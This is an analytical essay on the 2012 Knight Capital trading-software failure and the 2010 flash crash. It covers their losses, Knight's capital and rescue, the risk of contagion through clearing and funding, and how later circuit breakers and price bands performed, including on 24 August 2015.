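Knight's unwanted positions were about $3.5 billion of shares it owned in 80 companies and about $3.15 billion of shares it owed in 74 others. The $6.65 billion total was more than twice the $2.9 billion of shares that Knight held and owed, combined, at the end of June. But its net position, purchases minus sales, was only about $350 million.

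A small net position protects against moves in the whole market. If every share had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost $35 million on the shares it owned and gained $31.5 million on the shares it owed, for a net loss of $3.5 million. Share prices would have had to fall by more than 130% to cause a $460 million loss this way, which is impossible.

Knight lost money on both its purchases and its sales because its own orders had moved the prices. Suppose a faulty program buys 100,000 shares of stock A, pushing the price steadily from $20 to $22, and sells 100,000 shares of stock B, pushing the price steadily from $20 to $18. When both prices return to $20, the firm loses $100,000 on each stock. The total loss of $200,000 is as large as the firm's net position and equals 5% of its $4 million gross position.

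Knight's loss was about 7% of its gross position and came to a little over $10 million for each minute of trading. Popper (2012) reported the same rate in the New York Times the next day. The loss averaged about $2.2 million for each of the 212 small customer orders that set off the trading.

The price moves alone may not explain a loss this large. In the example, prices moved 10% but the firm lost only 5%, because it made half its trades before the price had moved far. At the same ratio, a 7% loss implies an average price move of about 14%. But the SEC counted only 37 stocks in which Knight dominated trading and the price moved more than 10%. Knight's positions may have been concentrated in those stocks. The router may also have bought and sold the same share repeatedly, losing the gap between the best bid and the best offer each time. The discount Knight gave when it sold the positions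 would account for some of the rest.

The example also shows why a limit based on losses might have reacted too late. Just before the program stops, A is at $22 and the firm has paid $21, while B is at $18 and the firm has sold at $19. At current prices, the positions show a profit of $200,000. The loss appears only when the buying and selling stop, or when the firm tries to get out. A limit on position size doesn't have this problem.

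### How long could Knight have kept losing money?

Knight Capital Group reported equity of $1,497 million on 30 June 2012. About $433 million of this was goodwill and other intangible assets, such as customer relationships, which are hard to turn into cash in an emergency. That leaves about $1,064 million of tangible equity.

Knight's net capital was much smaller because the rule counts only liquid funds. The company had two main US brokers, which merged at the close of business on 30 June. One had $197.1 million more net capital than the rule required, and the other had $73.0 million more, which gives the merged broker an excess of roughly $270 million. The gap between equity and usable capital was wide even within a single broker. The larger one had reported capital of $893.0 million six months earlier, in Knight Capital Americas' *Statement of Financial Condition*.

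The table estimates how long the router could have run before its losses used up each of these amounts. The steady estimate assumes Knight lost the same amount every minute. The accelerating estimate assumes each further purchase or sale moves the price as much as the last one, so twice the trading causes four times the loss. In the example above, a program that traded 200,000 shares of each stock would push the prices to $24 and $16 and lose $800,000 instead of $200,000.

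| What the losses would use up | Amount on 30 June 2012 | Steady losses | Accelerating losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess net capital of the US brokers | $270 million | 26 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Company's cash | $365 million | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Tangible equity | $1,064 million | 1 hour 44 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Total equity | $1,497 million | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes |

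Both estimates are rough. The router traded more slowly in the first minutes, and the failed repair probably sped it up later. Other traders would also have learned to profit from the faulty orders. That might have kept prices closer to normal, but it would have left Knight with even more unwanted shares. A firm can also fail long before it runs out of equity.

The first row is the most useful because the router exceeded that amount. A broker that falls below its minimum net capital must stop operating, yet on either estimate Knight's router used up the excess and kept trading for at least another ten minutes. The true margin was probably smaller, because the rule also deducts part of the value of the shares a broker holds, in case it has to sell them for less. A deduction of 15% of the long positions alone would have used up $270 million in about 23 minutes, even before any losses. The requirement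 didn't stop the router because nothing connected the net capital calculation to the router's orders.

Knight Capital Group told investors that its brokers had fully complied with their net capital requirements "at all times", but the SEC listed "significant net capital problems" among the consequences of the failure. The parent company may have put money into the broker in time, or Knight may have based its statement on calculations made after it had sold the positions. The SEC could also have meant that the broker's capital came close to the required minimum without falling below it.

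On the evening of 6 August, after investors had rescued the parent company with $400 million, the US broker had more than $300 million of excess net capital. If most of the investors' money went to the broker, its net capital would have been near or below the required minimum without that money.

### How Knight got rid of the shares

When the router stopped, Knight didn't know how much it would lose because it still held the positions. According to a CNBC report relayed in the blog post *All eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012), Knight was reluctant to sell on the open market, so its executives waited until official trading ended at 4 p.m. and then looked for a single buyer. Goldman Sachs reportedly bought everything in one block that evening. CNBC didn't name its sources, so the buyer's identity is less certain than the sale itself.

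Waiting to close the positions exposed Knight to little risk from the overall market, because the shares it owned and the shares it owed were nearly equal in value. A 2% fall in the whole market that afternoon would have cost Knight only about $7 million. Rushing to sell $3.5 billion of shares and buy back $3.15 billion of others could have cost far more, since other traders knew that Knight had to trade. But news about individual companies could still have hurt Knight, and a firm in its position could hardly keep such a large portfolio overnight.

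The same report said the bank charged $440 million for the transaction. Goldman Sachs can't have earned that amount, because $440 million was the whole loss that Knight announced the next day. Knight must have incurred much of the loss when prices returned to normal after the router stopped. The discount to the buyer added to the loss, but its size is unclear. Bob Pisani (2012), in *The Knight Fiasco*, another CNBC report, attributed the loss mainly to millions of duplicate trades.

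Knight announced an approximate pre-tax loss of $440 million the day after the failure. Fourteen months later, the SEC put the loss at more than $460 million. The SEC did not explain the increase, but most likely Knight added costs to its first estimate or corrected the value of some trades. The difference is less than 5% and doesn't affect the conclusions here.

### What the rescue cost the shareholders

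Selling the positions ended the risk of further trading losses, but Knight was still in danger. The loss equaled about 31% of its equity, or 43% of its tangible equity, and nearly four years of pre-tax profit at the rate of the first half of 2012. Knight was solvent on paper, with about two-thirds of its equity left, but its customers, lenders and trading partners could all leave within days, and some did.

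*On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers*, a Bloomberg report in InvestmentNews, cites an analyst who warned that Knight might break the conditions of its loans. He counted only about $70 million in its credit line, although Knight's filing showed a $200 million line with nothing borrowed at the end of June. Investors held $375 million of Knight's convertible notes and could demand repayment if somebody bought the company, which made a quick sale harder. The notes fell to about 67 cents on the dollar, so bond investors saw a serious risk that Knight's equity would not protect them.

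The router's trades were due to settle on Monday 6 August. If the block sale settled at about the same time, Knight needed cash only to cover its loss, but the loss exceeded all the cash it had at the end of June. Before the market opened that morning, a group of investors paid Knight $400 million. The group included Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). A loan would have provided cash but would not have replaced the lost equity.

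In return, the investors received preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, at roughly $1.50 each. Knight had only 97.8 million ordinary shares at the time, so if the investors converted all their preferred shares, they would own 73% of the company, and a shareholder who had owned 1% would own about 0.27%.

Knight issued the shares without a shareholder vote. The New York Stock Exchange normally requires a vote for such a large issue, but makes an exception when the delay would endanger the company. Knight Capital Group (2012) told its shareholders in a letter that without the money it might have lost the daily funding it needed for routine operations. The investors also refused to wait the usual ten days after the letter to convert their shares, so the exchange changed its rule to shorten the period.

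The rescue cost the old shareholders more than the faulty trades did. Subtracting $460 million from Knight's June equity and adding the $400 million from the new investors gives about $1,437 million, before any tax relief. On full conversion, the old shareholders' 27% of that would be worth less than $400 million, down from almost $1.5 billion. The new investors would hold about $1.05 billion, having paid $400 million. Book values probably overstate what Knight was worth by then, since customers were leaving and nobody could be sure the goodwill still had any value. But Knight also had to raise the money over a weekend, which let the investors demand better terms.

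Knight's shares traded at around $13.50 earlier in 2012 and fell to about $2.25 in August. At the October price of $2.64, the rescuers' shares would have been worth about $704 million on conversion.

Some of the lost business was slow to return. Gandel (2012) reported in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* that trading on Knight Match, one of Knight's trading systems, fell 44% from July to August. In November, Getco, a high-speed trading firm that had taken part in the rescue, offered to buy Knight. A rival, Virtu, was reportedly preparing a cash bid, and Knight's shares rose to $3.40, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital jumps on Getco buyout offer* (2012). Knight and Getco merged to form KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013, 11 months after the failure, in a deal that City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* valued at $1.4 billion.

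### The case for an outer bound

Knight's size still arguably limited the damage. Even if nobody had found the fault, Knight could not have kept trading for a week. It would have had to pay for the first day's purchases by Monday, and lenders who saw billions of dollars of unexplained positions would probably have withdrawn their daily funding sooner. NSCC could also have stopped acting for a member that was plainly about to fail. A much larger bank might have kept its lenders' confidence for longer and lost more before anyone outside forced it to stop. Limited liability also capped the shareholders' loss at the value of their shares.

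I think Knight's limited capital could have capped its loss over a few days, but it was too slow a limit for losses that grew by the minute. Outside lenders would probably have stopped Knight by the next morning, but the router could have used up all of Knight's equity well before noon on the first day.

Limited capital caps a firm's loss because the firm fails once the capital is gone. Any further losses then fall on its creditors and the clearing house.

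Knight's capital determined how much of the 1 August loss its own shareholders could pay, but it did not stop the trading or limit the loss. If Knight had started the day with $150 million of equity instead of $1.5 billion, the router would have sent the same orders at the same speed, other traders would have accepted them, and the loss would still have been about $460 million. Knight's shareholders would have lost their $150 million, and other people would have had to cover the remaining $310 million. With $15 billion of equity, the loss would have been about the same, but Knight might not have needed a rescue.

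## How close did either episode come to spreading through the financial system?

The flash crash spread from futures to shares and funds almost at once, but the clearing houses collected every payment on time. The danger was that prices would stay low until payments based on them came due. Knight's failure barely moved prices outside the shares its router was trading, but it left the firm, which handled a tenth of US share trading, short of money for five days, and the danger was that it would default.

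### How losses spread

Trouble in one firm or market can reach others in at least six ways:

- Arbitrage traders carry a fall in prices from one market to another.
- Clearing houses and lenders demand more margin when prices fall, and traders sell to raise the money.
- A clearing house has to complete the trades of a failed member, and may pass the loss on to its other members.
- Funds that can't put a sensible price on their holdings may treat investors unfairly or stop paying them.
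- Lenders withdraw credit from a firm they suspect of being in trouble.
- Investors lose confidence and stay away, which leaves fewer buyers for the next seller.

Demands for margin can push falling prices lower by forcing firms to sell. Suppose a firm with $10 million of its own money holds $100 million of shares, and its lender requires the firm's own money to stay at 10% of the holding. A 2% fall costs the firm $2 million. The remaining $8 million supports only $80 million of shares, so the firm must sell $18 million of the $98 million it has left. If that selling pushes the price down another 1%, the firm loses a further $0.8 million and has to sell another $7.2 million of shares. Other firms that own the same shares also lose money and may have to sell.

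This loop can run only as fast as people demand payment. Futures clearing houses had to settle gains and losses at least once a day, and share trades took up to three days to complete. A price could therefore fall and recover within minutes, before most people had to make any payment based on the lower price.

A systemic event is one that endangers the financial system as a whole. *Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012), a review for a UK government project on computer trading, sets out three conditions that a large fall in prices must meet to be systemic: investors lose confidence and withdraw, possibly for a long time; the fall spreads to other markets and impairs them; and institutions that the system depends on find it harder to raise money. Likewise, a technical failure that halts trading is systemic only if it has these consequences.

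### In 2010 prices spread, but defaults did not

The flash crash spread from the E-mini to shares, index funds and options. Schapiro told Congress that the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, rose above 40 for the first time in over a year. Cliff and Northrop, in *The Global Financial Markets*, another review for the same UK project, write that some exchange rates also swung wildly as traders tried to protect themselves. They give no figures for the swings, but note that the currency markets had no procedure for cancelling trades, so anyone who lost money there could not get it back.

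Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, thought such spillovers had become more likely. *The race to zero* (Haldane, 2011) described three routes: between shares and the derivatives based on them, between exchanges, and from one share to another. He found that for shares in the S&P 500, volatility was about 10 percentage points higher in 2005 to 2010 than in 1990 to 2004, and the correlation between shares was about 8 points higher. A given rise in volatility also came with a larger rise in correlation in the later period.

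Haldane suspected that high-frequency trading caused the pattern, though he accepted that other factors might explain it. An obvious one is the 2008 financial crisis, which fell in the later period and hit most companies at once. His figures are therefore weak evidence that fast trading caused the change, but better evidence that by 2010 a shock to one group of shares was likely to reach the others.

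The payment records show how far the losses travelled. Each evening a futures clearing house sets a settlement price for every contract, collects cash from members who have lost money at that price, and pays it to those who have gained. CFTC and SEC staff reported these sums for 6 May:

| Clearing house | For members' customers | For members' own accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | $2,903 million | $1,170 million | $4,073 million |
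| ICE Clear US | $121 million | $629 million | $750 million |

Members made all these payments on time. The totals cover every contract each house cleared, so only part of the money related to share indexes. They also count transfers from losers to winners, so they don't measure a loss to the system as a whole.

The exchanges sent in their trade data late that evening, and NSCC, the clearing house that guarantees trades in US shares, had to delay its end-of-day processing for a short time, mainly because so many trades had been cancelled. The options clearing house finished only slightly later than usual. Both then demanded substantially more margin because prices had fallen and become more volatile, and their members paid it on time on Friday morning. Cancelling trades had protected some sellers, but many more cancellations might have extended the delay into the next day's trading.

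This is good evidence that no clearing member defaulted, but weaker evidence that none would have defaulted in a slightly different crash, because the clearing houses used prices from after the rebound. An E-mini contract is worth $50 for each index point, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. A trader who held 1,000 contracts through a 3.20% fall, the Dow's loss at the close, would have owed about $1.8 million. At the Dow's low, a fall of 9.16%, the same trader would have owed about $5 million. If every contract at CME had moved in the same proportion, members would have had to pay about $11.7 billion that evening instead of $4.07 billion. This estimate is rough because contracts on interest rates or farm products need not have moved with shares.

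Some prices during the crash would have produced absurd demands for collateral. Haldane notes that Sotheby's traded at $99,999.99 while Accenture traded at a cent. At that price, somebody who had sold 100 borrowed Sotheby's shares at $34 would have shown a loss of nearly $10 million. The price was gone by the evening. According to Cliff and Northrop, US shares lost more than $850 billion in value as the Dow fell, and they recovered most of it before a clearing house or a fund had to use the prices.

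The effect on confidence is harder to judge. Schapiro said the crash had undermined confidence in the integrity of the markets, which is plausible, but she gave no measure of it. Most shares were trading normally within 20 minutes, so professional traders, at least, had not left for long. Ordinary investors may have withdrawn more gradually, but their reaction to the crash would be hard to separate from their worries about Greek debt.

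### What if the crash had come just before the close?

Cliff and Northrop regard the flash crash as a very near miss, and think only lucky timing prevented a worldwide collapse the next day, 7 May. In their scenario, prices collapse just before 4 p.m. and the exchanges close before the recovery can start. Traders in Tokyo see the largest one-day points fall in the Dow's history, with no explanation and a possible Greek default in the news, and they sell. London and the other European markets then open to heavy losses in both New York and Tokyo, and they fall too.

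The first part of the scenario is well supported. Funds had to value their holdings at the day's market prices, and Schapiro explained that they could do so on 6 May because the market was stable again by 4 p.m.

If the market had closed at its low, investors would have bought and sold fund units at the wrong prices. Suppose a fund has 10 million units and holds shares worth $100 million, but the closing prices value them at $91 million, or $9.10 a unit. An investor who orders $9.1 million of new units that day gets a million of them. When share prices recover, the fund owns $109.1 million for 11 million units, or about $9.92 each. The new investor has gained roughly $818,000, and the existing investors have lost the same amount. An investor who instead leaves the fund that day loses 90 cents a unit.

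These would have been injustices, but would not have made the fund insolvent. US funds may also estimate a fair value when they have no usable market price, though to do so a manager would have had to decide that evening that the closing prices of hundreds of large companies were wrong. The clearing houses also had some discretion, since they set their own settlement prices.

The later steps are much less certain:

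| Step | Support for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US shares close near their low | Nothing tied the crash to 2:45 p.m. | A possible accident of timing |
| Funds and clearing houses use the low prices | The rules and practice of the day | Well supported, with some discretion |
| Tokyo sells heavily | Cliff and Northrop's reasoning about traders | Conjecture |
| European markets collapse | The same reasoning | Conjecture |
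| Large firms default or lose their funding | No estimate of which firms, or how much they would owe | Conjecture |

Cliff and Northrop call selling the only rational reaction for a trader in Tokyo. But on 6 May, buyers in the US faced the same unexplained fall and started buying within minutes because the price looked like a bargain. Traders in Tokyo would have had four hours between the New York close and their own opening to consider whether the price really was a bargain. The E-mini also trades for most of the night, so if it had rebounded after 4 p.m. as quickly as it did that afternoon, they would have seen the recovery before their market opened.

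The strongest argument for the scenario is that people knew so little about the crash at the time. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation, so nobody could have offered a reliable one overnight. Many of the firms that withdrew on 6 May came back only after their staff had checked the data, and a crash at 3:55 would have left them no time to do that before the close. With a debt crisis under way in Europe, a trader might reasonably have assumed that somebody in New York was selling on real news.

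Foreign exchanges also had safeguards that the scenario leaves out. Schapiro told Congress that some foreign regulators had circuit breakers linked to the American ones, and that others could halt individual securities. These halts might have slowed a fall in Tokyo or London, but they would not have supplied buyers.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner whom Cliff and Northrop quote, worried instead about a morning crash. He argued that with European markets open, it could have become a global economic event, because traders arbitrage shares and futures across borders. A morning crash would have spread faster than a late one, but the recovery could have spread just as fast. However, before 2 p.m., a 10% fall in the Dow would have triggered the market-wide circuit breaker and halted US trading for an hour. European traders might then have seen American prices stuck at their lows for that hour,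 much as Tokyo traders would have in the late-crash scenario.

A crash that late in the day was unlikely. The New York exchanges are open for 390 minutes a day. If such a crash were equally likely to start at any moment, the market would close during its worst five minutes about 1.3% of the time, and at some point in the 20-minute episode about 5% of the time. The true chance may be somewhat higher, because traders often become more nervous through the afternoon on a day of bad news.

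Even if the market had closed at its low, the one-day fall of 9% would have been modest compared with past crashes. Bloomfield and Wetherilt cite a study by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa, who counted 232 stock market crashes in 30 countries, each a fall of at least 25%, often over several years. Only 71 of them came during or next to a recession. Prices would have had to keep falling for some time to reach that 25% threshold, and even then a recession would probably not have accompanied the crash.

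### What would a Knight default have done?

Knight's router disrupted trading in 154 stocks, about 2% of the securities that SEC staff had counted on US exchanges two years earlier. It bought nearly as much as it sold, so it did not push the whole market up or down. According to the SEC's order, Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones. There was therefore little danger of the disruption spreading through linked prices. The serious questions were whether other firms could replace Knight and who would have paid if it had failed before the rescue.

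Bloomfield and Wetherilt list three criteria that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, uses to decide whether an institution matters to the whole system: its size, how easily others can replace it, and how closely it is connected to other firms. Knight was large, handling 10% of trading. If it had closed, the remaining firms and exchanges would have had to take on about 11% more each, on average. That is small compared with the nearly tenfold jump in volume that some dealers faced during the flash crash.

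Knight's customers could also leave easily. The orders that set off the faulty code came from other brokers, who could send them elsewhere. According to CFTC and SEC staff, public venues that displayed their prices handled more than 70% of US share trading in September 2009. Knight also had many competitors among dealers. The sharp drop in trading on Knight Match in August 2012 may partly reflect a quiet month, but it suggests that customers found alternatives. Trading in the shares of very small companies would probably have been disrupted more, since few dealers handle them.

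The effect of a Knight default on NSCC would have depended on the day it happened. The faulty trades were made on a Wednesday and were due to settle the following Monday, and NSCC's guarantee may not have begun until midnight on Thursday.

If Knight had failed on Thursday morning, NSCC might have refused to complete the faulty trades, which it would not yet have guaranteed. Somebody who had sold Knight a $20 share for $22 would then have had to find another buyer at $20. Together, Knight's counterparties could have lost roughly what they had gained at its expense, up to about $460 million. Knight had made 4 million trades, so the loss would have been spread over many people. But a dealer who had already bought replacement shares would have been left holding twice as many as intended, and some thinly capitalised firms might have struggled.

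If Knight had failed over the weekend instead, the loss would have fallen first on NSCC. When a member defaults, NSCC stops acting for it, completes its outstanding trades, and sells or buys shares to close the positions. NSCC covers any loss with the failed member's own deposit first. If that is too small, it can draw on other resources, including other members' deposits, so one broker's software failure could have cost other brokers money.

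The block sale on Wednesday evening greatly reduced this risk. Without it, NSCC might have had to pay $3.5 billion for the shares Knight had bought, and find $3.15 billion of shares that Knight had sold without owning. It would then have had to trade out of both positions while everybody knew it was doing so. If the block sale settled through NSCC at the same time, most of these obligations cancelled out, leaving a cash shortfall about the size of Knight's loss.

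The sale probably also spared Knight a large demand for margin. NSCC based its margin requirements on the risk of a member's positions, and Knight's unwanted positions, at $6.65 billion, were more than twice everything it had held and owed in June. Extra margin of 5% on them would have been about $330 million, nearly all of the $365 million in cash that Knight had at the end of June. A solvent firm can still fail if it can't meet such a demand by the next morning.

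Creditors would probably have recovered their money even so. Subtracting the $460 million loss from Knight's tangible equity leaves about $604 million. If a liquidator had sold Knight's ordinary positions, about $2.9 billion in all, and lost 7% on them, the same rate as on the faulty trades, the loss would have been about $200 million, well within the remaining equity. If the block sale had fallen through and the liquidator had also had to sell the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, a further loss of about 6.3% on everything would have used up that equity. The calculation leaves out legal costs and lost business, and the broker that belonged to NSCC had only part of the group's equity. It still suggests that other firms would have lost serious money only if the liquidation had gone badly.

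Customers might have fared worse if Knight had failed. When the futures broker MF Global failed in 2011, its customers recovered 72% of their money on US futures exchanges within a few months but could not use it during the critical first weeks, according to the *2012 Annual Report* of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US regulators set up after the 2008 crisis. MF Global's arrangements for keeping customers' money separate had failed, and there is no sign of that at Knight. But even a well-run liquidation takes time, and customers of a failed broker can't always sell when they want to.

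Withdrawn credit threatened Knight more than anybody else. FSOC warned in the same report that if a large dealer defaulted, its lenders might rush to sell the securities it had pledged to them. Prices would fall, other firms would lose capital, and they might have to sell too. Dealers in the market FSOC was describing needed $1.7 trillion of funding every afternoon, and Knight's ordinary share positions totaled less than 0.2% of that. A forced sale might have moved the prices of those shares, but it could hardly have started a spiral on that scale.

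Knight's competitors also seem to have kept their own funding, since several of them helped pay for its rescue within days. In a credit crisis, they would have been hoarding cash. Banks were stronger too. FSOC put the main capital ratio of US-owned bank groups at 13.3% in early 2012, the highest in more than ten years. If the same software failure had happened in the autumn of 2008, Knight might not have found anyone to rescue it.

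### Was the flash crash a fluke or a warning?

US officials mostly treated fast trading as a weakness to manage. FSOC's *2011 Annual Report* (2011) concluded that regulators should keep up with changes in how markets work. A year later, FSOC described the flash crash as a temporary withdrawal of liquidity. It listed high-speed trading among "potential control weaknesses", separately from inherent dangers such as runs on short-term funding. But it also warned that the risk was opaque and hard to monitor, and that a liquidity shortage could harm markets more generally.

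Official reports sounded somewhat more worried after Knight's loss. The *2013 Annual Report* of the Office of Financial Research, the US Treasury's research body on financial stability, warned that operational failures could destabilise payment, clearing and settlement systems. According to Markets Media's *OFR Cites High-Frequency Risks*, the report called automated trading a key source of such risk. The same article says that FSOC's report for that year named technological failures, natural disasters and cyberattacks as possible causes of serious stress. These warnings cover far more than brokers' software, so Knight's loss can be only one of the reasons for them.

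Haldane was more troubled by the lack of an agreed explanation for the crash than by the crash itself. Regulators and traders still could not agree on its cause 14 months later, and he thought this uncertainty made it potentially systemic. Without knowing why prices collapsed, nobody can say how much worse the next collapse might be. He also praised the CME's five-second pause, so he didn't regard the markets as defenceless.

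Several of the more alarmed accounts draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued that serious accidents are practically inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part affects the next before anyone can step in. Cliff and Northrop call the flash crash a "normal failure" in this sense. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant and rejects the idea that the crash was a fluke. Haldane cites both Perrow and Cliff's earlier work. Because these accounts did not reach their conclusion independently, their agreement is weaker evidence for it.

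Perrow's theory fits trading much better than it fits clearing. An arbitrage program can spread a price fall from Chicago to New York in milliseconds, but in 2010 and 2012 a clearing house usually waited until evening to collect money, and a share trade took days to settle. That delay gave the exchanges time to cancel trades in 2010 and gave Knight a weekend to find investors. It also left everyone who had traded with a failing firm exposed to that firm for those few days, but in these two episodes the delay probably helped more than it hurt.

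Financial regulators have no agreed numerical limit for the risk of a market collapse. Bloomfield and Wetherilt contrast this with British nuclear safety rules, under which the risk of an accident killing 100 or more people at a new plant should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year. Without such a limit, one expert can call the flash crash a narrow escape and another a brief disturbance, even if they agree on the facts.

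### How likely was a wider crisis?

The flash crash as it happened came nowhere near causing a chain of defaults. The fall in prices spread almost completely through the US markets, but prices recovered before the evening's payments, and the clearing members paid in full. A crash just before the close would have been more dangerous. Given a crash that day, the chance of it coming that late was perhaps 1% to 5%. Even if one in five such late crashes had brought down large financial firms, which is probably too high a guess, the chance of a crisis would have been 1% at most. That is low for a single afternoon, but uncomfortably high if such crashes became common.

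Without new money, Knight probably would have failed within days. Even if it had failed, serious losses at other firms would have been unlikely, and a general financial crisis very unlikely, because Knight was easy to replace and small compared with the markets that funded it. Knight lost less than it might have because its unwanted purchases and sales nearly balanced. If all 212 customer orders had been orders to buy, the router could have left Knight with $6.65 billion of shares and nothing to offset them. A 5% fall in the market before Knight found a buyer would then have added more than $330 million to its loss.

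## What happened when similar failures met other safeguards?

Later market failures allow a rough comparison, because the trading programs stayed narrow while the safeguards around them differed. The comparison is seriously limited because there are only a few well-documented cases, from markets as different as US government bonds and cryptocurrencies. Some began with one firm's mistake and others with real bad news, which a halt can't undo. The public also rarely hears about faulty programs that a broker or exchange stops within seconds. These cases can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that markets never recover without a halt, but they can't establish how much any one safeguard achieves.

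### How limit up-limit down works

Limit up-limit down replaced the single-stock circuit breakers in stages from April 2013. It is meant to prevent trades at bad prices, not to react to them. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), it works as follows:

1. A central data processor averages the prices of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. This average is the reference price. Once set, it stays for at least 30 seconds and then changes only if the new average differs by 1% or more.
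2. The processor adds a percentage to the reference price and subtracts the same percentage, which gives an upper and a lower band. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands.
3. If the lowest offer falls to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, the share enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. Trades within the bands can continue.
4. If nobody fills or cancels the quotes at the band within those 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses on all venues for five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then reopens it with an auction.

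The percentage depends on the type of security and its previous closing price:

| Previous close | Large companies and heavily traded ETFs | Other shares and ETFs |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day for everything in the middle column and for shares priced at $3 or less in the last column.

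For a large company with a reference price of $25, the bands are $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer drops to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state, and trading pauses unless buyers take the offer or the seller withdraws it within 15 seconds. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states but only 10,763 pauses, about 43 a day. Both numbers had risen by more than a fifth since 2024. The committee, made up of the exchanges and FINRA, concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. The committee's counts measure how often the rule takes effect, but not how prices would have moved without it.

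### Applying the bands to 2010 and 2012

Procter & Gamble would have been in the 5% group. Its shares were at about $61.50 when they began to fall on 6 May 2010, so the lower band would have been about $58.43, and nobody could have sold at $39.37 in the first plunge. If sellers had kept offering shares at the band and nobody had bought them, trading would have paused after 15 seconds.

The price could still have fallen further after the pause. But if each auction had reopened the share at the price where it paused, the share would have paused eight times before trading at $39.37. That would have taken more than 40 minutes, twice as long as the whole episode. An auction can reopen a share at a lower price, so the rule doesn't guarantee a slow fall, but it gives buyers several chances to notice a bargain.

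The bands would have done much less where Knight's router moved a share's price slowly. In the earlier example, a faulty program pushes a $40 share up by 60 cents a minute. After five minutes the price is $43 and the average of the past five minutes is $41.50. Even allowing for the delay in updating the reference price, the share stays just below the upper band. It could reach $67 after 45 minutes without a pause. At 80 cents a minute, it would touch the band soon after the third minute.

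A large number of faulty orders may even make the rule less sensitive. The reference price is an average of trades, so a program that trades heavily at the latest prices moves the reference price and the bands toward those prices.

The price-band rule would still have caught more of Knight's trading than the 2012 circuit breakers did. It applies from 9:30, whereas Nasdaq's breakers then started at 9:45, and smaller companies' stocks now have a 10% band instead of a 30% trigger. But like the 2012 pauses, the bands would not have switched off Knight's router.

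### The revised market-wide thresholds

The new market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect in 2013, uses the S&P 500 in place of the 30 companies in the Dow. Its thresholds are lower than those of 2010 and its halts are shorter:

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
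| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The index had fallen 7% or more during the day only 16 times since 1962, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges, FINRA and several large trading and investment firms.

If the S&P 500 fell about as far as the Dow on 6 May 2010, the new rule would have halted all share trading from shortly before the bottom until about 3:00 p.m. Without a halt, prices had recovered by then. A halt would have protected investors whose shares sold for a cent in those minutes, but it might also have delayed the recovery and given people longer to worry.

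The new rule would not have helped much in a crash just before the close, the scenario that most alarmed Cliff and Northrop. A 9% fall at 3:55 p.m. would still not halt the market, and the bands for large companies would be twice their usual width.

### 24 August 2015: pauses that slowed the recovery

Limit up-limit down had its first serious test on a morning of heavy selling that followed a slump in Chinese shares. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close, according to *Equity Market Volatility*, a research note by SEC staff.

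Trading paused 1,278 times on August 24, 2015. Exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs, accounted for 1,058 of the pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. These pauses were concentrated in 327 products, and about 80% of exchange-traded products had none. SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 ETFs with listed options and found that trading in one paused 11 times.

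Many pauses came when prices were already recovering. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) counted 773 pauses at the upper band and 505 at the lower one. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reported that 60% of pauses came while prices were rising. Novick and her co-authors worked for BlackRock, a fund manager whose ETFs were affected, but Nadig's figure agrees with theirs.

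Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a unit, but a rush of market orders makes the fund open at $30. The opening price becomes the reference price, so with a 5% band nobody can pay more than $31.50. Buyers bid up to that price, sellers have no reason to accept it, and trading pauses. If each auction reopens the fund at the price where it paused, the fund needs ten pauses to get back to $50, which takes more than 50 minutes. In 2015 the bands were wider just after the opening, and an auction could move the price further than this, but the same problem remained. The bands are designed on the assumption that recent prices are roughly right, so they hold back the buyers who would correct those prices when they are wrong.

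Dealers also had trouble working out what the funds were worth. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to SEC staff findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. If a fund's underlying shares haven't opened or are paused, a dealer who buys the fund has to guess their value and can't easily sell them to offset the risk.

Three funds that track the S&P 500 had nearly identical holdings but traded differently. SPY and VOO followed the index futures fairly closely, and the gap between their best bid and best offer was about six times its normal width. Trading in the third fund, IVV, paused twice, and between the pauses its gap widened to more than 250 times the normal level.

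This suggests that the pauses did damage, although IVV may have paused because its market was already in trouble. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the ETF pauses to a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of liquidity, so a pause can result from a bad market as well as cause one. In either case, people who sold funds near their lows bore the cost.

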